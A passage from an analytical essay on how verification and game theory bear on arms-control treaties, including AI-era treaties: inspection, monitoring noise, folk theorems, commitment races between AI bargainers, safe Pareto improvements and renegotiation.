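| 10% | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 90% | −2.50 | −1.35 | −0.75 |

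A state that trusts its rival does best with an informal understanding. If it becomes less sure of the rival, it will want a written treaty with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. A state that is almost certain its rival would cheat won't sign anything. If it becomes less certain of this, a treaty with inspectors becomes worth the gamble, which Vaynman calls risking. So uncertainty can lead both trusting and distrustful states to agreements, although most scholars associate it with conflict.

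In the same example, if inspectors caught cheating at once and exposed no secrets, the treaty would be worth 2(1 − p), which is positive even when the rival is 90 percent likely to cheat.

Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval is a major source of this uncertainty. A new leader or a wave of protests gives foreign governments reason to doubt what they thought they knew, even if they can't tell whether the change is for the better. At a meeting with Ronald Reagan in September 1987, for example, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been writing memos about Reagan's troubles at home. The two countries signed the INF Treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped.

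Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same title as the book, used statistical data on all such agreements from 1816 to 2007. For each pair of states, the data record whether they signed an agreement and how much information it required them to share. The book's measures of volatility include changes of leader or cabinet, as well as demonstrations, riots and strikes. Vaynman estimates how these affect the chance of an agreement and its level of monitoring, accounting for factors such as the balance of power and whether both states are democracies.

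In the dissertation, leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, even with controls for other causes. Such upheaval led pairs of states that had been fairly cooperative towards lightly monitored agreements, and bitter competitors towards agreements with intrusive inspection.

New leaders might sign more treaties because some of them want peace, as Gorbachev did. Vaynman's explanation would be more convincing if agreements also followed the arrival of apparent hawks, as they sometimes have. Menachem Begin's right-wing party won Israel's election in 1977, and Israel made peace with Egypt in 1979. A Hindu nationalist party came to power in India in 1998 and tested nuclear weapons, yet in Lahore the following year, India and Pakistan agreed on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They still fought in Kashmir a few months later.

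The finding is a problem for optimists who want AI to bind future governments, because changes of leadership seem to create many of the opportunities for new treaties.

### Why inspected treaties can look fragile

Vaynman's theory helps explain why the agreements without inspectors lasted longer. States demand inspectors when they doubt each other, and treaties between such states are more likely to fail anyway. Comparing the lifespans of treaties with and without inspectors is therefore a poor way to judge whether inspection helps treaties last.

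Suppose that without inspectors, 20 percent of treaties between friendly states and 60 percent of treaties between bitter rivals would fail. The friendly states do without inspectors, while the rivals insist on them. If inspectors prevent half of the rivals' failures, 30 percent of the inspected treaties still fail, compared with 20 percent of the others. Someone who looked only at these two figures would conclude that inspectors had made treaties more likely to fail.

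Differences in what treaties cover also distort the comparison. Negotiators kept inspectors out of the 1963 test ban by excluding the tests that were hardest to detect from the treaty. The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons before it signed the convention banning them. Such treaties can last a long time without inspectors because compliance is easy to see or the banned activity is easy to give up.

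Some treaties also had lifespans fixed in advance. SALT I lasted five years because its negotiators meant it to be temporary, and START I ended on the date set in its text. New START lasted fifteen years, the most its text allowed, through a ten-year term and a single five-year extension. Statistical controls can correct for some of these differences, but no dataset fully records how much two governments trusted each other when they signed.

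A fairer test would follow the same two states under the same limits when inspections stop for a reason unrelated to trust. The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020. At the end of 2022, after almost three years without visits, the State Department judged that Russia was probably still below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It also said that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By then Russia's refusal, not the pandemic, was keeping inspectors out, so the later evidence is a weaker test. In 2024, American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year.

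So the limits held, or nearly held, for almost six years without inspectors. This suggests Russia had other reasons to comply, perhaps including the cost of building more weapons during a war. But the United States still had its satellites and nine years of detailed records from earlier inspections. A new treaty with a more secretive rival would start without such records or a habit of compliance.

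### What inspectors did achieve

Inspectors have rarely saved a treaty that one side wanted to leave, but they have helped states sign and carry out agreements they would otherwise have refused. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each watched the other. Inspectors have also confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared. However, Syria used such weapons after joining, and Perkovich notes that Russia has used them in assassinations.

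The Iran deal shows how negotiators can leave out the most sensitive places. It let inspectors thoroughly monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that easy access to those bases would have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack, so a deal that included that access might have been impossible.

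Inspection can also make later agreements cheaper to verify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the United States and Russia set out to make START I's procedures simpler and less expensive. They also counted warheads more accurately. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START limited the warheads actually deployed and let inspectors check, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

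Inspection is useful partly because it prevents false alarms. Many missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and satellites can count launchers much more easily than the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to those on its submarines. American planners who can't look inside may therefore prepare for some 2,200 warheads when there are 1,550, even before counting bombers, and Russian planners can make the same mistake about American missiles. Each side's precautions would then give the other a reason to load the warheads it had kept in storage.

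## Is perfect monitoring enough to sustain cooperation?

No treaty has ever had inspectors who missed nothing, so we can't learn from history how much they would achieve. Game theorists have studied the question by assuming perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees all the others' past actions without error. Cooperation is then possible in many repeated games, but only under conditions that inspectors can't create.

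### What the folk theorem requires

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the standard version of the folk theorem, which covers players who repeat the same game without end. If an outcome gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it, and the players are patient enough, then some set of strategies produces that outcome on average. Under these strategies, no player ever gains by departing from its own, even in the middle of a punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1. Steady compliance gives each state 3, so it qualifies, but so do many worse outcomes.

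The theorem requires four conditions. First, there must be no known last round. If a treaty runs for exactly ten rounds, neither state fears retaliation in the tenth, so both arm. Because both can foresee this, cooperating in the ninth round can't preserve cooperation in the tenth, so they arm in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Second, the players must care enough about the future. Third, punishments must hurt the cheater, and the others must be willing to carry them out. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to punish anyone who fails to punish, although two real states might prefer to cancel a punishment that hurts them both. If there are three or more players, their interests must also differ enough for the group to reward those who punish. Fourth, the players must see breaches, which is the only condition that better monitoring directly provides.

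The payoffs used earlier show how much patience is necessary. Both states comply until one of them arms, and then both arm forever. A state that keeps complying gets 3 a round. A cheater gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of

4(1 − δ) + δ.

This is no more than 3 if δ is at least 1/3. Retaliation doesn't have to be permanent. One round of mutual arming lowers the cheater's payoff by 2 in the next round, which is enough to cancel its gain of 1 if δ is at least 1/2.

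If a round is a year, a state only has to value next year a third as much as this year for cooperation to hold. But this assumes that its rival notices any breach and responds within a year.

### What faster detection buys

Now suppose that the rival takes L rounds to respond. The cheater gets 4 in each of those rounds, so its average becomes

4(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ,

and complying is at least as good only if δᴸ is at least 1/3. For a lag of ten rounds, δ must be about 0.90. The longest lags that still deter cheating are as follows.

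| Discount factor per year | If cheating pays 4 a year | If cheating pays 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 0.99 | 109 years | 68 years |

Faster detection therefore makes up for impatience. If inspectors cut the lag from ten years to one, they can also deter states with discount factors between about 0.33 and 0.90. More patient states would have complied anyway. The shorter lag could matter for a leader who sees an even chance of losing power within the year and may care little about what happens afterwards.

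Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how fast responses affect cooperation. Pairs of students played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds at a time and then switched partners. Some could change their move whenever they liked and immediately saw the other player's moves. Others could respond only at the end of each of eight equal intervals, and a third group made one choice for the whole minute. The stakes and the length of the game were the same for everyone. With instant responses, the median pair cooperated about 90 percent of the time in most versions of the game. With eight intervals the rate was less than half as high, and with a single choice it was close to zero. When the researchers varied the number of intervals from two to sixty, cooperation rose steadily as the intervals got shorter.

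This is surprising because everyone knew when the minute would end, so cooperation should have unravelled from the last moment backwards. It partly did in earlier experiments with ten-round games, where most people cooperated at first but rarely after the eighth round. Friedman and Oprea draw on an explanation by the economist Roy Radner. In a game of 60 rounds with the payoffs used here, a state that plans to arm only in the last round, or once its rival has armed, never scores more than 2 points below the best it could have scored. A state that arms in round 40 against a rival that would have waited until round 60 gives up 38 points. Waiting too long is therefore nearly always safer than arming too early, as long as being caught unarmed once does little harm. That was true for the students, who could not eliminate each other from the game.

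### Noisy evidence

Evidence about real treaties is often less clear than a rival's move on a screen. Suppose both states see a separate report on each state's action after every round, and each report independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If they retaliate forever after the first report of cheating, the treaty has a 19 percent chance of ending in each round even when both comply. With δ at 0.9, their average payoff falls from 3 to about 1.74. They could overlook some reports of cheating, but that would also make cheating more attractive.

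Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how far patience can make up for poor evidence. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy monitoring,

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The gain is what a player would add to its payoff in an average round by cheating. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the pattern of reports. It is zero if the reports look the same either way, and if each report is right with probability π it equals

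(2π − 1)² / [π(1 − π)].

The variance of a player's payoffs matters because reports can deter cheating only if a bad report lowers the player's future payoffs, which requires those payoffs to vary.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating gains a state 1. Let the variance be 0.25, which is about what the two states would have if both complied in 93 percent of rounds and both armed in the rest. With δ at 0.9, the bound becomes

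1 ≤ √(9 × detectability × 0.25),

so detectability must be at least about 0.44. Reports that are right 66 percent of the time would just meet this requirement. With δ at 0.99, the minimum falls to about 0.04, and reports that are right 55 percent of the time would do, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee cooperation, but Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for cases where all players see the same reports. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, and no type of report is too rare, the players can sustain almost any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-shot equilibrium.

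The bound also limits what AI could add simply by working faster. If inspectors reviewed the evidence every month instead of every year, the monthly discount factor would be about 0.991 and the required detectability about 0.035 a month. Over twelve months that comes to about 0.42, almost the same as with annual reviews. Frequent reviews help when clear evidence already exists but no one has noticed it. They help much less when evidence builds up slowly. In that case, AI would have to find new kinds of evidence or get more out of the old.

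It also matters who sees the reports. If A alone sees a false report that B has cheated, and A retaliates, B sees an unprovoked attack. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies players who know that everyone is patient but not exactly how patient, which is probably true of most governments. It looks for strategies that form an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. With perfect monitoring, a version of the folk theorem holds. If each player privately sees its own noisy evidence, and the two players' errors are unrelated, the only such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma has both players defecting in every round. A monitor that gave both states the same report could therefore be valuable even if it were no more accurate than their own spies.

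### Treaties with many members

A signal that works well for a treaty with two members may be useless for one with two hundred. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of breaking the treaty by accident in any round, and inspectors report only whether anyone broke it. With two members, inspectors report a violation about 4 percent of the time when both are trying to comply, and every time one of them cheats. With 190 members, they report a violation about 98 percent of the time even if everyone is trying to comply, so deliberate cheating hardly changes how often they report one.

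Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that when members make independent errors like these, the information needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the group's size. They measure information by channel capacity, the most that a round of reports can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what the members did. Cooperation is impossible if channel capacity per member is much smaller than 1 − δ.

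Random audits use information almost as efficiently as any other method. Suppose cheating gains a member 1, and a member caught in an audit loses 2 in every later round. If each member has a 10 percent chance of an audit each round, and audits are accurate, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1 ≤ 0.1 × 2δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.83. The size of the treaty makes no difference to this figure, but inspectors need an average of 19 audits a round for 190 members and only one for ten.

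The penalty also has to fall on the member that cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the whole group is punished whenever there are too many breaches, cooperation in a large group requires an unrealistic amount of patience, because one member's behaviour almost never determines whether the punishment happens. Their example of a large group that punishes individuals is Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and rule-breakers can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. But the federation is backed by the Canadian legal system, so although it shows the value of individual penalties, it is weaker evidence that states could impose them on each other.

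Large groups also cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a shared good if a few members never contribute, even if the group can pay those who do (Sugaya and Wolitzky, *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, 2022). A treaty between two superpowers avoids these problems. Cheap automated checks would be much more useful in a treaty that had to cover thousands of companies, but someone would still need the power to penalise each company separately.

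### Breaches that end the game

The folk theorem assumes that the victim of a breach is still there to retaliate. With breakout, it may not be. Let a state that cheats for one round have a probability b of gaining a decisive advantage, after which it gets 11 in every later round while its rival suffers a far greater loss. Otherwise the rival retaliates as before. The cheater can expect an average of

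4(1 − δ) + δ[11b + (1 − b)].

Once b is above 20 percent, this exceeds 3 at every discount factor, so a state does better by cheating even if inspectors see the breach perfectly, and however patient both states are. Faster detection helps only if it lets the rival respond in time to reduce b.

Patience can even make matters worse. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) studies firms that can drive each other out of business for good. A firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which changes randomly over time. If no new firms can enter and certain other conditions hold, patient firms always start a price war immediately and continue it until at most one is left. Like the declining state, a firm that is strong today may later be too weak to resist its rival, while the gains from winning now last indefinitely. Wiseman also found that the possibility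 of new entrants can make cooperation easier, perhaps because it makes victory less permanent. States might likewise find it easier to cooperate if a lead in AI is likely to be temporary.

Cooperation also becomes harder if the states expect their relationship to end soon. Suppose both see a 20 percent chance each year that one of them will gain a decisive lead in AI, whether or not they comply with the treaty. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the longest lag that deters cheating falls from ten years to three. If the yearly chance is 65 percent, the discount factor is about 0.32, and even a one-year lag is too long. If they expect the contest to end on a known date, the treaty can unravel like the ten-round game. AI may therefore speed up detection while giving states less reason to care about being detected.

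### When openness helps the cheat

More information can also help a cheat choose the best moment. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) examined why members of several European cartels, groups of companies that illegally agree to keep prices high, deliberately hid their sales figures from one another. Makers of isostatic graphite, for example, passed round a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its sales, so that they all saw only the total. This was puzzling because economists usually assume that cartel members want to know as much as possible about each other's sales, so that they can catch anyone who breaks the agreement.

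In the paper's main model, each firm agrees to sell only in its home market. A firm can easily tell if a rival has invaded its market, so more data about the rival's prices and sales would not help it detect cheating. But the data would show when the rival's market was most worth invading. Under these conditions, better information raises the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement. The paper's evidence from real cartels is suggestive, and the statistical link it finds between dividing up markets and hiding detailed figures is weak.

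A treaty could have the same problem. Suppose a state gains 2 by cheating when its rival's defences are weak and nothing when they are strong, and that each is equally likely. If the state can't tell which is the case, it expects to gain 1 by cheating, so it complies if δ is at least 1/3. If inspections reveal when the defences are weak, the state can wait until then to cheat and gain 2, so it complies only if δ is at least 1/2.

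Here a rival's secrets help a state cheat, whereas Coe and Vaynman worried that they would help it fight. A monitor that reported only on compliance would avoid both problems, and in Coe and Vaynman's model such a monitor always makes a deal possible. When information about a rival also helps detect cheating, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that an intermediate amount of openness can be best.

Openness cannot cause this kind of harm if the players already know all the relevant circumstances, see the same reports, and base their actions only on those reports. They can agree to ignore any extra detail that would cause trouble. But nobody can enforce a state's promise to ignore what it has learned privately.

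### How people respond to monitoring

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of monitoring in a laboratory. According to a 2015 version of the paper, 206 people in New York played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in pairs. After every round there was a 90 percent chance of another, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. In the first group, each player saw exactly what the other had done. In the second, both players saw the same reports on both their moves, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. In the third, each player privately saw one such report about the other. The average payoffs for each pair of moves were the same in all three groups. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in the last four games of each session.

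| Monitoring | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy reports that both players saw | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy reports that only one player saw | 61% | 46% |

Over all rounds, people cooperated significantly more with shared noisy reports than with perfect monitoring, and about as much with private noisy reports as with perfect monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues found that players adapted their strategies. With perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies retaliated after a single defection, but with noisy reports, people were more willing to let one bad report pass. This makes sense, because a player who cooperates twice has only a 1 percent chance of getting two bad reports, while one who defects twice has an 81 percent chance.

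Other experiments are less encouraging about noise. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) found that players earned less as shared reports became less accurate. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares shared and private reports under several sets of payoffs, and finds that sharing increased cooperation only when cooperating was costly and brought too little benefit. If arms treaties have similar payoffs, shared evidence may matter more for them than the New York results suggest.

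The reports in New York were also fairly good. A report that is right 90 percent of the time has a detectability of about 7, far above the 0.44 required in the earlier example, so we can learn little from the experiment about treaties whose evidence is barely good enough. It also doesn't show that larger groups would do as well. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people who kept the same partner learned to cooperate. In groups of 6 or 14, people changed partners every round and saw only what their own partners did. They could not sustain cooperation, even where theory allowed it.

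With perfect monitoring, the New York players still cooperated less than half the time. Defecting against a cooperative partner gained a player 8 points on average, and under permanent retaliation the player would have lost 22.4 points in every later round. A discount factor of about 0.26 would therefore have been enough to sustain cooperation, and the players had 0.9. Neither hidden cheating nor too low a discount factor explains the low cooperation. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects a partner always to defect can do no better than defect too.

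## Which of the many possible agreements would emerge?

Theory alone doesn't determine whether a pair like the New York players will settle on cooperation or constant defection. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Rival states have more options than peace or an arms race, because the folk theorem also allows many unequal treaties.

### Stable tribute

Suppose a treaty in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma requires B always to comply but lets A arm in every second round. A gets 4 and B gets 0 in the rounds when A arms, and both get 3 in the others, so A averages 3.5 per round and B averages 1.5. The treaty favors A, but if B breaks it, both sides arm from then on and B gets only 1 per round.

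B is most tempted to cheat when both should comply, because it would get 4 at once and escape the tribute due in the next round. It still does better by keeping the treaty if

3/(1 + δ) ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ,

which is true when δ is at least about 0.77. A fair peace needs a δ of only 1/3. States with a δ of 0.5 could therefore keep a fair peace but not this tribute, while at 0.9 either would hold, and so would an arms race. Greater patience makes more orders possible, including bad ones.

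The terms could be harsher, with A arming in almost two thirds of the rounds before B would do better by rebelling. If a lead in AI meant that B could get only 0.3 from an arms race instead of 1, A could arm in almost 90 percent of the rounds, and even then inspectors would find both sides in full compliance.

In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) proved that in games like this one, any behaviour observed over a limited time fits some equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. For example, A might arm while B complies for ten years, after which both comply forever. With δ at 0.9, B expects an average payoff of 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 from going along, slightly more than the 1 it would get by rebelling. An observer would see only domination in the first decade and only a fair peace after it. Rasmusen concludes that anyone who favours one equilibrium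 must explain why the players would choose it over the others.

### The advantage of binding oneself first

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both states gain if both can bind themselves. Commitment is more dangerous when both want an agreement but disagree about its terms. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each can either insist on 60 or be willing to settle for 40. If both are willing to settle, they split it evenly and get 50 each. If both insist, they fight, and each gets 20.

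| | B will settle | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A will settle | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A insists | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If A binds itself to insist and B finds out in time, B does best by settling for 40. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting your own options can be an advantage. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a commitment is only valuable if the other side believes it. A driver might convince the other by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

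Governments can usually back down, and their rivals know it. AI that made a government's promises believable would also make its demands believable.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead AI systems to bind themselves too early. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its choices will give in to a rival that has already committed. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, before it has learned much about the situation. Which agent counts as first depends on how much each knew about the other's commitments when it made its own, so it need not be the one that committed earlier in time.

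In the example above, let p be the chance that the rival has already bound itself to insist, and assume that otherwise it will settle. Insisting is then worth 60 − 40p and settling is worth 50 − 10p, so insisting is better whenever p is below one third. If each state puts p at 20 percent, both bind themselves to insist and each ends up with 20. Each chose correctly given its estimate, but both estimates were wrong, and neither state could back down once it found out.

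In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each AI could include an escape clause that lowers its demand if the two demands prove incompatible. But a rival that knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI has a reason to leave it out.

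It isn't clear how serious the danger is. Kokotajlo held these claims weakly, and has since argued that real agents are unlikely to start out caring only about consequences. People have habits and norms that make them resist bullies, and AI systems may acquire similar ones. If most rivals would resist, an early demand is more likely to cause a fight than a surrender. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for superintelligent AIs, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes the method could at least keep slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

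### Agreeing on what is fair

If an equal split stood out as the outcome both states expected, known as a focal point, neither would need to fight over the terms. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) suggest that feelings about fairness may act as a commitment to punish greedy proposers.

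A focal point works only if both sides find the same outcome obvious and expect each other to do so. Between a country of 50 million people and one of 150 million, an equal split could mean 50/50, with the same share for each country, or 25/75, with the same share for each person. If each country chose the version that favored it, their demands would add up to 125% of what was available. Japan and the Western naval powers had a similar dispute over whether fairness meant equal fleets.

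A reply to Kokotajlo's post proposes a way to resist unfair demands without always fighting. Suppose refusal would leave both sides with nothing, B thinks 50 is fair, and A demands 60. B accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so A expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 and gains nothing by demanding more than 50. If A sincerely thinks 60 is fair, the talks fail only about one time in six, which is far better than certain conflict but still a terrible risk if failure means nuclear war.

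Economists have also proposed formulas for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose there is 100 to share, neither side gets anything without a deal, and B has no use for more than 60. Nash's formula gives each side 50, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. If each side commits to the formula that favours it, they demand 112.5 in total. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish anyone who asks for more than a fair share, and that go to war because they use different formulas to decide what is fair.

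Even a shared formula isn't enough if the parties disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the first war example, the stronger state valued war at 60 for itself and 20 for its rival, so Nash's formula gives it 70. If a more confident weaker state valued war at 50 for itself and 30 for the stronger state, the same formula would give the weaker state 60. Their demands would then add up to 130, even though both applied the formula honestly.

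### Why the parties might refuse a mediator

A mediator could toss a coin and tell the winner to insist on 60 and the loser to settle for 40. Neither would gain by disobeying, because a loser who insisted would get 20 instead of 40. Each state gets 50 on average, and they never fight.

But a state that is 90 percent sure its rival will back down expects

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56

without the mediator. If both are this confident, both refuse the coin toss, although at least one of them must be wrong about who will back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that players may also claim to be confident when they aren't, in order to get better terms. A mediator with accurate forecasts could help only if both sides believed them. It might also have interests of its own, and then the parties would need some way to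 bind the mediator.

### Making a clash cost less

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe if it doesn't depend on how the parties would otherwise have played the game. In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a delegate, who can send the army to claim the desert or hold back.

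| | B holds back | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A claims | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The countries could instead agree to raise no armies and have their delegates decide whether to send an unarmed leader to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But the countries instruct the delegates to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3. The delegates then face the same choice as before, so they should claim or hold back in the same cases.

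The pretence is essential because delegates who treated a clash as harmless would always claim the desert. A country that had expected its rival to back down would then lose its advantage and reject the scheme. The new instructions must also take effect only if both countries adopt them; otherwise one country could send its army. A copy-matching program can impose this condition.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate claims the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The scheme would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't have to agree on these probabilities, or even estimate them. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, they only need to believe that the delegates will ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and will play games with the same structure in the same way.

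*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also assumes that players will play games with the same structure alike. This seems plausible for a delegate that considers only the payoffs in its instructions, but less so for one that also takes into account that no army is waiting. Researchers could test the assumption by having AI delegates play both versions of the game many times and comparing how often they claim the desert in each.

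DiGiovanni describes a related method in which AIs bargain as usual but, if the talks fail, accept the result of a simulated war. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent. The method works only if the loser cannot start the real war afterwards. Powell objected to lotteries because the loser could still do so.

Designers could also protect an AI against threats by giving it a surrogate goal, something otherwise unimportant that it cares about slightly more than its real goal. An extortionist would then threaten the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. DiGiovanni warns that surrogate goals may work only if AIs adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. AIs that rush to make those commitments could therefore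 lose one way to limit the harm the rush causes.

### Why cheaper conflict may not be enough

If conflict does less damage, the parties may demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands are incompatible. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers such a program and can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the division of 100, that payoff is 40, so two states that both insisted on 60 would get 40 each instead of 20.

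But suppose both states know about this fallback before they choose their demands. Insisting brings a state 60 if the other settles and 40 if the other also insists, so it is never worse than settling. Both insist and get 40. Both would do better in an equilibrium of the game without the fallback, where each insists a third of the time and gets about 46.7 on average, even though they fight one time in nine.

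To avoid this, each side must make the same demands it would make if its rival had rejected the scheme. A rival would want proof of this before joining, which requires checking both what a program does now and what it would have done in different circumstances.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied agreements in which the players make symbolic moves, perhaps on paper, and binding rules turn the result into real actions and payments. They tested several methods on 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common and larger on average. But it also tended to make choosing among improvements harder, because the players could bargain over who pays whom.

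In another version, the players sell an outside investor a contract that pays out when their symbolic game ends badly. In one game of Chicken, a crash would leave the players 24 worse off in total than any other outcome. They agree never to crash, and to pay the investor 24 if their symbolic moves collide. If the investor expects a collision one time in 36, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players share that price, which raises their combined average payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. The players don't need to agree on how likely a collision is, though the investor needs an estimate. Two nuclear powers would have trouble finding an investor who could collect a sum equal to the cost of a war.

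### What calling an order an equilibrium leaves open

The equilibrium test rules out treaties that would collapse as soon as a party noticed a profitable breach. But it assumes that the parties already expect one another to follow the same terms. The two states that bound themselves to insist on 60 were not in equilibrium, yet each acted sensibly given its beliefs. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that some common ways of thinking about AI bargaining are confused. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the essay singles out the assumption that agents play an equilibrium, and instead recommends studying what they may believe.

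Treaty designers can sometimes compare rules without predicting the result. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends reasoning about safe Pareto improvements to choices between whole games. If each outcome under one set of rules corresponds to a better outcome under another, the second set is preferable however people play.

Predicting which order will arise takes more information than knowing that an agreement can be enforced. In the first war example, both states would prefer either a 61/39 split or a 79/21 split to fighting, and a perfect enforcer could uphold either one. Its reliability would not determine which split they sign, or prevent them from fighting over the difference before the enforcer was switched on. Both outcomes depend on what each state expects if the talks fail and on the commitments it has already made.

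## Would punishments be carried out, and should machines do it?

Each state will keep a treaty only if it expects the other to punish a breach. Iklé doubted that governments would do so, mostly because of political obstacles. Game theory adds another difficulty, which is that the violator and the victim may both prefer to leave a breach unpunished, even if both see it immediately and neither has voters to worry about.

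### The temptation to forgive

Suppose the two states in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma agree that if either of them arms, both will arm forever, and then B cheats. If they carry out the threat, each gets 1 a round from then on, but if they go back to complying, each gets 3. Neither can gain by abandoning the punishment alone, because a state that complies while its rival arms gets 0, but both gain if they abandon it together. B could have predicted this before it cheated, so the threat deters it much less.

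Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who believe they can cooperate won't give it up just because one of them once cheated. Ray (2006), in lecture notes with the same title, gives an example of how this can undermine cooperation. Two players meet twice. In the first round each can get 4, but either could cheat and get 5. The second round has two stable outcomes worth having, one that gives each player 3 and one that gives each 1. The players could agree to choose the better outcome if nobody cheats and the worse one otherwise, so that a cheater would gain 1 and then lose 2. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the better outcome even after someone has cheated. A cheater then gains 1 and loses nothing, so the players can't sustain the 4 in the first round.

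An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly prefer to cancel its punishments once they fall due. Farrell and Maskin's basic version, weak renegotiation-proofness, requires that no player can gain by departing from the agreement alone, even during a punishment. It also requires that the players' prospects under the agreement are never better for both of them at one point than at another. The threat to arm forever fails this second condition, because both states are better off under the peace than under the punishment.

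The test is weak. Even an agreement to arm in every round passes, because it contains nothing better to switch to. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) summarises a stronger test, which also compares an agreement with every other agreement that passes the weak one. Evans and Maskin proved that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have an agreement that passes the weak test and wastes nothing.

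### A punishment the victim wants to carry out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the solution is to punish only the violator. For one round after a breach, the violator complies while the victim arms. Then both comply again.

| | Round of the breach | Next round | Every later round |
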